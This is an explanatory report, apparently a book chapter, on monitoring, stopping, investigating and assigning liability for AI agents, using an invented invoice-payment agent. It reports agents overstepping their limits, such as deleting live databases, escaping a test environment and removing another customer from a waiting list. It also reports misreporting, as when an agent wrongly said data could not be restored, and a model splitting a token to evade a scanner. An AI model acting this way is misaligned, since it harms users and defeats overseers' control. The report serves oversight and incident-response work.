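An invoice agent asked on Friday why it paid a supplier on Monday does not remember Monday's run. The model receives all or part of the log and composes a likely explanation, much as it would for another agent's log. This explanation can help an investigator find the relevant entries, but it adds no evidence to what the log contains.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it comes from the run itself and may have influenced what followed. It is still incomplete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning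 mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), with hints that were harder to use. When models had to work through several steps to use a hint, their written reasoning almost always showed that they had done so. A complicated fraud by the invoice agent would therefore probably leave traces in its reasoning, but an instruction to skip the bank check is easy to follow and might leave none.

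Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not hold for agents in use today. Written reasoning is still worth keeping where the model's developer provides it. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning were considerably better at detecting misbehaviour than those that saw only its actions and final answers. Some developers return only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenTelemetry's records do not include a model's private reasoning.

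An investigator should check the agent's written reasoning against the other records. If the agent wrote "The account number matches, so I will pay", entries 4 and 5 confirm that a check found a match, but not that the agent paid because of it. To test that, the company can run a copy of the agent 100 times on the same invoice, with the payment system disconnected and the bank-details check set to report a mismatch. If the copy tries to pay in eight of those runs, a mismatch does not reliably stop the agent from paying, as its explanation implied it would.

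## Watching agents while they act and stopping them

Testing a copy of the invoice agent may explain a bad payment, but by then the money may already be with a fraudster. A live check examines an action before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to limit the harm. It can be a fixed rule, a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour, a second AI model that reads what the agent is doing, or a person who approves chosen actions. The invented company could use all four on the invoice agent:

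| Point in the run | Check | What it can notice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the email arrives | Second model scans the email and PDF | Hidden instructions | A false invoice that contains no instructions |
| Before the payment | Fixed rules in the payment system | An amount over €5,000; an account that is not in the supplier database | A false account number that someone has already put in the database |
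| Before the payment, if the supplier's account number is new | A person rings the supplier and then approves | A change of bank that the supplier never requested | Any fraud, if the person approves without ringing |
| Throughout the day | Comparison with usual behaviour | 40 searches for one invoice; a burst of payments at night | One false payment of an ordinary size |
| After the run | Second model reads the whole run | A skipped bank check | Nothing in particular, but the money has gone |

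### What each kind of check can notice

Fixed rules are predictable and take little computation, and no wording in a supplier's email can change them. But they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. If the agent pays an €8,000 invoice in two parts of €4,000, each payment is under the €5,000 limit. Preventing this requires another rule, which limits the total paid per invoice.

An organisation can detect problems it did not predict by comparing an agent's behaviour with what is usual for it. A program counts events such as tool calls per run, payments per hour and refused requests, and raises an alarm when a count is far outside its normal range. The Australian Government's technical standard for agentic AI requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously, and suggests alerts for unusually high processor or model use. These alerts would reveal an agent stuck in a loop, but they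 would also raise false alarms during the year-end rush.

A second model can judge whether an action fits the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent before they take effect. It is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, because these could lead it to allow something dangerous. This also means it cannot trace where a detail came from. If the invoice agent were about to pay €3,480 to an account, such a reviewer would have the details of the payment, but could not tell whether the account number came from the supplier database or from a false invoice.

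Checking actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

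### A thousand false alarms a day

Monitors have to find a few harmful actions among a great many harmless ones. The company's 80 agents make a million tool calls a day. Suppose 10 of them are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Although the monitor classifies 99.9% of calls correctly, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. An employee who spends three minutes on each alarm would need about 50 hours to check one day's alarms.

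The company could run a second, slower check on each alarm. Suppose this check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. Alternatively, the company could monitor only the calls that make payments or change important records. Suppose agents make 20,000 of these calls a day, including 8 of the 10 harmful calls.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
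|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all calls | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, with a second check | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| One monitor on 20,000 selected calls | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| Selected calls and a second check | 6.5 | 1 | 87% |

Each improvement in the last column lets more harmful calls through. In the bottom row, an employee has only seven or eight alarms to look at, but three or four harmful calls a day get through. The company should therefore select calls by the harm they could do, and use fixed rules on the rest.

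Anthropic's reviewer shows the same trade-off. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff. A slower second stage, which re-examined only the blocked actions, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

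At a million calls a day, a 0.4% false alarm rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms daily. Anthropic can tolerate this because most false alarms never reach a person. The program gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and prompts the user. The same approach could work for an invoice agent's searches, but a second attempt at a blocked payment should probably go to a person.

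### What organisations found in their own agents

*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system analysed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents in the five months to March 2026. About 1,000 sessions led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none led to an alert of the highest severity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It could therefore detect harm but not prevent it. The alert counts also don't measure how much the monitor missed.

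More serious cases emerged within months. OpenAI told the long-running model to post the results of one test only to the company's Slack. The test's instructions were to post them to GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the closed environment meant to block outside access, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI's tests before internal release had not revealed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model, retrained it, added the monitor that reads whole sequences, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI gives no counts, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour.

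In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted another case in which OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened the coverage, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

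OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds. The first inspects the model's internal activity, the second is a model that reviews the session, and the last two investigate what the others flag. Most companies could copy only part of this, because customers of a closed model cannot inspect its internal activity.

Anthropic reports three harmful actions that its reviewer blocked inside the company. In the first, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In the second, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs in progress. In the third, an agent requested full administrative control when it only needed to read billing data. All three agents were trying to complete legitimate tasks, so a monitor designed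 only to detect attackers could have missed these actions.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably false alarms. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

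An outside test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the reviewer missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions never reached the reviewer because the agent carried them out by editing project files, which Anthropic allows without review. The results need not conflict, since a monitor's miss rate depends heavily on the cases in the test. A company should measure the miss rate on its own agents' work, including actions that bypass the monitor.

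### When people catch errors and when they approve by habit

According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent rejected 39% of its proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. But most of the requests were probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so we can't tell from these rates alone who was careless.

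In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

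Adding a person to the automatic reviewer would have helped very little in this test, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. Real employees might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer, which gives it an interest in the results. But neither caveat easily explains the decline within sessions, which fits NIST's warning about constant requests.

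Frequent requests also lead people to switch approval off. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests disabled. An organisation that relies on employees to approve agents' actions should therefore check their approval settings as well as their decisions.

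Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if the reviews are few and careful. If an employee had to approve only the invoice agent's payments to new or changed accounts, they might get four requests a day, instead of more than 200 for all payments. Each request could show the old and new account numbers and a phone number from the signed contract, since a fraudster may have supplied the phone number in the email.

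The company can test this approval step by occasionally adding a false request that cannot lead to a payment. If the approver accepts 17 out of 20 of these, approval offers little protection, and the company can reduce the number of requests or change the information they include. The company should use the results to improve the procedure rather than to punish the approver, who may have 15 seconds for each decision.

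### How to stop an agent

Once someone decides that the invoice agent must stop, the company has four things to do:

| Step | In the invented company | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tokens | Stop issuing tokens to A-014 and block it in the payment system | Existing tokens may keep working; the agent may hold a password that nobody listed |
| Halt running tasks | Switch off the mailbox trigger, then end every copy of the agent | Hosting software may restart a program that has stopped; the bank may already have the payment |
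| Stop agents it started | Use the task number to find and end them | Some may run in a supplier's cloud; the bank-details agent also serves other agents |
| Undo its actions | Correct the ledger and ask the bank to recall payments | The recipient may have moved the money; nobody can make a person forget an email |

The company should first block the agent in the payment system, because that protects the money even if the other steps take an hour. It must then switch off the trigger before ending the running copies of the agent, or the next invoice will start a new copy. Someone has to compare payments with the ledger before the agent restarts, as after a sudden withdrawal of a delegation.

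An organisation needs to be able to stop an agent from outside, by ending the program or refusing its requests. An agent that is only sent a message to stop might misread it or finish its current task first. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of this kind, which tracks every job that runs a model in the company's research systems. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the system itself fails, so a fault there cannot leave models running unsupervised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the wider safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

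The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model, which may be long after the first harmful action. In its August account, OpenAI says it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With the same timings, an agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds could make 360 payments before staff decided to stop it and three or four more before it stopped. The company would gain little from a faster switch, but could gain much more by holding payments to new accounts until the evening, so that staff could cancel them before the bank received them.

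Some effects remain even after a quick response. OpenAI soon withdrew the results its model had posted to GitHub, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited the withdrawn post. If the recruitment agent emailed an applicant's salary history to the wrong person, the company could ask the recipient to delete it but could not be sure that they had.

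The Australian Government's standard recommends ways to halt agents quickly and return systems to their last known safe state. Restoring the ledger from Sunday's backup would also erase the correct entries that employees and other agents made on Monday, so the company needs to use the action log to find the agent's entries and reverse them one by one. It should practise on a test system, where it may discover the restarting program or the unlisted password before a real emergency.

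### Gradual change in behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change without any single action looking wrong. The model's developer may release a new version, an engineer may edit the instructions, or the agent may store notes from earlier tasks and rely on them later. This gradual change is called behavioural drift. Suppose the invoice agent sends doubtful invoices to an employee. Each month its owner takes a random sample of 1,000 invoices and counts how many of them the agent sent:

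| Month | Invoices sent to an employee | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February | 40 | 4.0% |
| March | 34 | 3.4% |
| April | 28 | 2.8% |
| May | 22 | 2.2% |

Each monthly fall is small enough to be chance, but a fall as large as the one from February to May would happen by chance only about once in 50 times. A monitor that compares each month with the one before would probably raise no alarm as the new behaviour gradually became its baseline. The company should also compare each month with the period when it approved the agent.

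If the agent starts sending fewer invoices to an employee, it may be missing problems, or suppliers may be sending clearer invoices. To find out which, the company can save 200 invoices from February, including some that the agent should refuse, and run them every month through a copy of the agent that is disconnected from live systems. The copy needs the live agent's current instructions and stored notes, and it needs to process each invoice several times because its answers vary. If it sends the same share of the old invoices to an employee as the agent did in February, the change is probably in the new invoices. If it sends fewer, the agent has changed, and its owner can look for the cause by restoring the old instructions, notes or model version one at a time.

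An agent's behaviour can also change during a single long task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the long-running model to do better. To check for this, a company can compare how often an agent breaks a rule in the first and last hours of long runs. The company can also start a new run for each task, as the invoice agent does for each email.

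Drift becomes a legal problem for agents in high-risk uses, such as the recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. They add that it is difficult to tell whether a change in behaviour is one the provider anticipated or a substantial modification of the system. A monthly test on saved applications would give the company dated evidence of how the rankings had changed. The test would not show whether the original rankings were fair, so the company has to check this before using them as the baseline.

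## Investigating an incident and deciding who is responsible

On Tuesday 23 March 2027, the packaging supplier calls the invented company to ask why it has not received €4,800 for an order it delivered in February. The payment system shows that the invoice agent paid the invoice on 9 March, into an account ending 9026. The supplier has never had that account, and the agent had acted on a forged email when it paid.

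Before looking for causes, the company should block the agent in the payment system and ask its bank to recall the money. After two weeks the false account is probably empty, but if there were more recent false payments, the bank may still be able to recover them.

### Tracing the false payment

The investigators first copy both agents' logs, the gateway log, the payment system's entries, the supplier database's change history, the authorisation server's token records, and the forged email with its full technical header. They also save the agents' instructions, stored notes and model versions as of 9 March, and switch off automatic deletion. Someone other than the agents' owners should do this, since the owners may be held responsible for the payment. The investigators also check the log's fingerprints against the outside auditor's copy.

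The log contains these entries for the payment:

| No. | Time | Agent | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:13:40 | Invoice agent, A-014 | Open email 6120 and the attached invoice | Opened |
| 2 | 10:13:52 | A-014 | Look up order 41102 | Found, €4,800 |
| 3 | 10:14:03 | A-014 | Ask A-015 to update the supplier's account number and check it | Match |
| 4 | 10:14:09 | Bank-details agent, A-015 | Change the number in the supplier database from 4417 to 9026 | Changed |
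| 5 | 10:14:12 | A-015 | Read the number | 9026 |
| 6 | 10:14:30 | A-014 | Pay €4,800 | Accepted |

Next, the investigators check which tokens were used and who was behind them. The payment token was valid and named the head of accounts payable, who knew nothing of this payment. All the requests passed through the gateway from the agents' own servers, so a stolen token, as in the Drift thefts, is unlikely. The token for entry 4 let A-015 change the supplier database, which it should only have been able to read. An engineer had requested the extra permission on 22 February for a one-day clean-up of suppliers' details, and the finance systems manager, who owns A-015, approved it without an end date.

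The investigators then look for the input that changed the agent's plan. Entry 3 is the first unusual step, because A-014 normally asks A-015 to check an account number and never to update one. By then the model had received only the order and the email, which included a sentence stating that the supplier had changed banks and wanted its details updated before payment. To test whether this sentence changed the plan, the company runs disconnected copies of the agent 50 times with the original email and 50 times with the sentence removed. If the copies ask for an update in 46 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence almost certainly changed the plan.

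The email's header shows that the sender's address differed from the supplier's by one letter, but not how the fraudster knew the order number and the amount. An intruder may have read the supplier's mailbox or the company's own, and investigators cannot tell which from the agents' logs.

The company also has to find out which control should have stopped the payment:

| Control | What happened on 9 March |
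|---|---|
| Scan of incoming email for hidden instructions | The request was in plain view, so the scan found nothing hidden |
| Read-only access to the supplier database for A-015 | The permission from 22 February was still in force |
| Payments only to accounts in the supplier database | A-015 had entered the false account 21 seconds earlier |
| Phone call before the first payment to a changed account | The payment system updates its list of changed accounts at night, so it missed that morning's change |
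| Limit of €5,000 | The invoice was for €4,800 |

Either read-only access or the phone call would have been enough to prevent the incident. Restoring read-only access takes a minute. Fixing the nightly update takes more work but protects against more, because the phone call would also catch a false account that an employee had entered.

Finally, the investigators list other payments that the same fault may have affected. They find only this payment to account 9026, but they also find that A-015 changed eleven account numbers after 22 February. Eight match the clean-up list, and three followed emails. Staff ring those three suppliers, using phone numbers from signed contracts, and learn that one change was genuine and two were false. The second false account had received €2,150 and €1,900, which brings the loss to €8,850. The company should also search every mailbox for the forged address,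 since the fraudster may have written to employees too. Some incidents start legal reporting deadlines, which run while the investigation continues.

### The same payment with poorer records

Suppose the fraudster had sent the email in September 2026, before the security team knew about the invoice agent. The invoice agent was then using a clerk's login, the bank-details agent shared a service account with several programs, and the company had no gateway log.

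| Question | March 2027 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the payment? | A-014, for the head of accounts payable | The clerk, the agent or an intruder |
| Who changed the account number? | A-015, at A-014's request | One of several programs |
| Why? | A sentence in the email, which tests can confirm | Perhaps the email, which arrived 50 seconds before the payment |
| What else may be false? | 11 changes | All 340 changes the shared account made that month |

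A person could hardly read an email, find the order, change the supplier's details and make the payment in 50 seconds, so the timing suggests a program, though it could be an intruder's. The company would have to check all 340 changes with suppliers, and the clerk, whose name is on the payment, could be accused of fraud and have no way to disprove it.

### What the records showed in three real incidents

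In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that a freeze on all changes was in force at the time. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and promised a refund and an investigation "to determine exactly what happened".

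Nobody disputed what the agent had done, but its reasons were less clear. It wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, which is weak evidence because it wrote this afterwards and had just been wrong about the recovery. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which reduces the danger whatever the agent's reasons were.

A similar deletion in April 2026 left better technical evidence. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion caused an outage of more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, including the exact command. The agent had found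 an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway's system treated the request like one from an ordinary script and deleted the data immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website would have been reversible for 48 hours.

In this case too, the first reports overstated the damage. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, saying that three months of reservations were gone because the latest backups had been stored with the live data. Railway later recovered everything. It kept separate disaster backups, which had looked unavailable because of the deletion. An organisation should therefore ask its hosting company what data can be restored before announcing a loss or rebuilding records by hand.

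The Australian gym-booking case of August 2026 rests mainly on the user's own account and his messages with the agent. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that people doubted the story because the user, "Andrew", works for a company that sells AI products. Nobody specified which version of Anthropic's Claude he used. The reports also differ on what he asked for. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes an account in which Andrew asked whether he could move to the top of a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up. The agent replied that it had "tested" a weakness by removing the first person on the list, and that Andrew had moved from fourth place to third.

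Whether the message was a question or an order matters because someone who asks a question has less reason to expect that a stranger will lose their place. A complete copy of the messages would establish the wording, but investigators would still have to decide how much blame belongs to the booking software, which let any customer cancel another's reservation.

### Causing harm, answering for it and being liable

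People use "responsible" to mean three things. Someone helped cause an incident if it would not have happened without them. Someone is answerable if the organisation's rules require them to explain what happened and put it right. Someone is legally liable if a court can order them to pay compensation or a penalty.

The fraudster, the engineer's request, the missing end date, the nightly update and the model's reaction to the email were all necessary for the €4,800 payment to happen. Only some of the people involved are answerable for it, and the company will probably bear the loss. It still owes the supplier €4,800, because paying a fraudster does not normally settle a debt.

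No accounts clerk took part in the payment, so none is responsible for the loss. If the payment system had held the payment and an employee had approved it without phoning the supplier, that employee would have helped to cause the loss. How responsible they were would depend on how many requests they had to handle and whether they knew they were supposed to phone. Employers usually bear the cost of ordinary mistakes at work.

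The owners are answerable for their agents' access even if they never saw the payment. The finance systems manager has to explain why A-015's permission had no end date. The head of accounts payable has to explain why A-014 could ask another agent to change bank details, and say whether anyone redrew the access map after 22 February. Being named in the register does not by itself make either of them personally liable.

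Management decided that agents could make payments and how many people would supervise them. Blycha and colleagues argue that not knowing about agents that staff use without approval does not excuse directors, who must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. They base this mainly on Australian, British and American company law, and a court would still examine what each director did. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* asks how a director can show that an agent's actions were reasonable, lawful and in line with what the organisation intended. The invented company's directors would rely largely on the access map and the approval records to show this.

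The company built the invoice agent itself, so no outside supplier is responsible for the agent's design. The company may have a claim against the supplier of the payment system if the contract promised an immediate check for changed accounts. It bought its recruitment agent, so an American case cited by Blycha and colleagues is relevant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court ruled in 2024 that a claim could proceed against a supplier of applicant-screening software on the basis that it had acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether the supplier was liable.

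The model's developer is less directly connected to the payment. The loss would not have happened if the model had ignored the sentence in the email, but the developer did not give A-015 permission to change the database and could not see that anyone else had given it. A claim against a developer is easier to imagine when the developer's own testing causes the harm. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

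### Blaming people who had no control

Investigators can easily blame whoever was nearest to the agent. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring PocketOS's agent when it deleted the database and could do nothing about it. The deletion took nine seconds. A rule that held the person watching responsible for the result would have put the blame on Crane, who had no means of preventing the loss.

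Amazon disputed a press account of what caused an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The report said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It called the event extremely limited and said it affected one service in one region. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon has an internal report on the cause but never made it public.

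Both explanations may be true, because wrong access settings explain why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in calling the problem user error. But Amazon's remedy went beyond the individual user by requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

Blaming the wrong person also leaves the fault in place. If the invented company dismissed the engineer who requested the permission, A-015 could still change the database, the nightly update would still miss changes, and other engineers would be slower to report their own mistakes.

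The opposite mistake is to blame the system so generally that nobody has to act. Crane attributed the PocketOS deletion to "systemic failures", and the evidence supports that, but each failure needed someone to fix it. Railway changed its deletion command, and PocketOS could replace a token that gave access to its whole account. A fair test is whether a person could have prevented the harm with the knowledge, time and authority they had. The finance systems manager could have set an end date in a few seconds, while the engineer could have suggested one but not approved it.

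The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the code requires developers of general-purpose AI models to assign for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not apply to the invented company, but the same arrangement would suit it. The board could oversee the agents, the heads of department own them, the security team monitor them, and internal auditors check the others' work. An owner who has no time to review permissions could then report the lack of resources before an incident.

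### Who should be liable in law

The simplest legal view is that an agent is a tool and its user is responsible for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can be responsible even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do, because the legal test is whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. They also argue that organisations should expect agents to take more unauthorised and irreversible actions, since several cases have already been published.

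This view has a practical weakness when liability depends on fault. The victim must usually prove that the organisation was careless, but the organisation holds the logs. Strict liability would remove that burden because it requires no proof of fault. It would also make the organisation pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. The organisation chose to use the agent and profits from it, which is a good reason to make it pay. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents if they cannot manage and insure the risk.

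Companies can also divide liability by contract, which lets them assign a risk to whoever can control it, though the stronger party often decides. For example, JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If the invented company had bought its invoice agent for €300 a month, under a contract that capped the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the supplier would pay at most €3,600 of the €8,850 loss, even if the agent's design was entirely to blame. A contract between two companies also cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it, such as the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

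In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that holding people and companies liable will not be enough. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each AI action to a human who may be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They compare agents with employees. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law may hold the company liable for poor supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime. Similarly, someone who uses an agent may take every reasonable care and still be unable to predict or watch each decision it makes.

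Their solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Its human owners must be identifiable.
2. A digital certificate accompanies everything it does. Without the certificate, an action does not count legally as the A-corp's.
3. The owner gives the certificate to a managing AI, which can grant other AIs narrow permissions.
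4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own money and computing power.

AIs need these resources for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect a managing AI to protect them by taking precautions and sharing control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that fail to do this would run out of resources and disappear. The survivors would behave as coherent units that respond to legal penalties.

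Other scholars would keep responsibility with humans. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They reply that an AI need not be conscious to be penalised, as long as it changes its behaviour when a penalty would obstruct its goals. Lynn LoPucki argues for banning companies run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful for crime and could move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues respond that an A-corp has identifiable owners, and that governments could require companies to follow the rules to gain access to American markets and computing power.

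A company might also put its riskiest agents in an A-corp with very little money, leaving victims with little or nothing to collect. Arbel and colleagues would still let courts hold the owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But victims would then have to prove what the owners could have done, which is much the same problem they face today.

The proposal would do little to prevent the false payment. The invoice agent starts afresh for each email and has no money of its own, so it could neither remember a fine nor pay one. It was also trying to pay a genuine supplier, so the threat of a penalty would not have deterred it. A managing AI with money at stake might have set stricter checks, but so might a finance department in the same position. The proposal makes more sense for agents that run for months and control their own budgets. Blycha and colleagues propose a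 less radical system, in which a register ties each agent to one or more existing people or companies.

### EU product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

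The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product, but the new ones expressly include software and AI systems. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. As ActuIA explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand can be liable under these rules. A court deciding whether a product was defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

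The directive makes records more important. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer does not. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can use a complete action log to try to rebut these presumptions.

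Only individuals, and those who take over their claims, such as heirs and insurers, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss without one of these harms is not covered, so the invented company cannot recover its €8,850. PocketOS could not have claimed either, because it is a company and its data was professional. Nor could the gym customer, who lost only a place in a queue. A person whose consumer agent deleted family photographs might have a claim.

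The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed separately in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps for fault-based claims, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

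The argument resumed in autumn 2026, amid renewed calls for legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. Until they agree, a company that loses money through an agent has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which differs between member states.

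## Telling records of agents' actions apart from labels on AI-generated content

AI may have written the forged email behind the €4,800 payment. If the email had carried a mark showing this, the investigators would have learned how the fraudster produced the text, but not which agent changed the supplier's account number or who had given it permission. The mark would not have been a sign of fraud either, because honest suppliers also use AI to write emails.

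Content marking uses machine-readable signals or visible labels to show that AI made or altered a text, image, audio recording or video. An action log records what an agent did and on whose authority. The two are easy to confuse because the EU AI Act's introductory text lists "logging methods" among the ways to mark content. There, logging means keeping copies of an AI system's output.

| | Content marking | Action log |
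|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A text, image, recording or video | An action, whether or not it produces content |
| Who uses it | Anyone who comes across the content | The organisation, its auditors and sometimes a regulator or court |
| Where it is | In the content or attached to it | In the organisation's own systems |
| What it can help prove | That AI made or altered the content | Which agent acted, on whose authority and with what effect |
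| How it fails | An edit, upload or screenshot removes it; someone adds a false one | An entry is missing or false; someone changes it later |

A label on AI-generated content has to travel with the content, so it may be lost once the content leaves the organisation. A log of the agent's actions avoids this problem because it stays inside the organisation, but a supplier who receives an email from the agent cannot consult it.

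### How marks work and what removes them

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA's *Content Credentials* consist of statements, called assertions, about matters such as how the file was created and edited. The software that makes or edits the file ties these statements to it cryptographically and signs them. Anyone can then check whether the statements have changed since they were signed.

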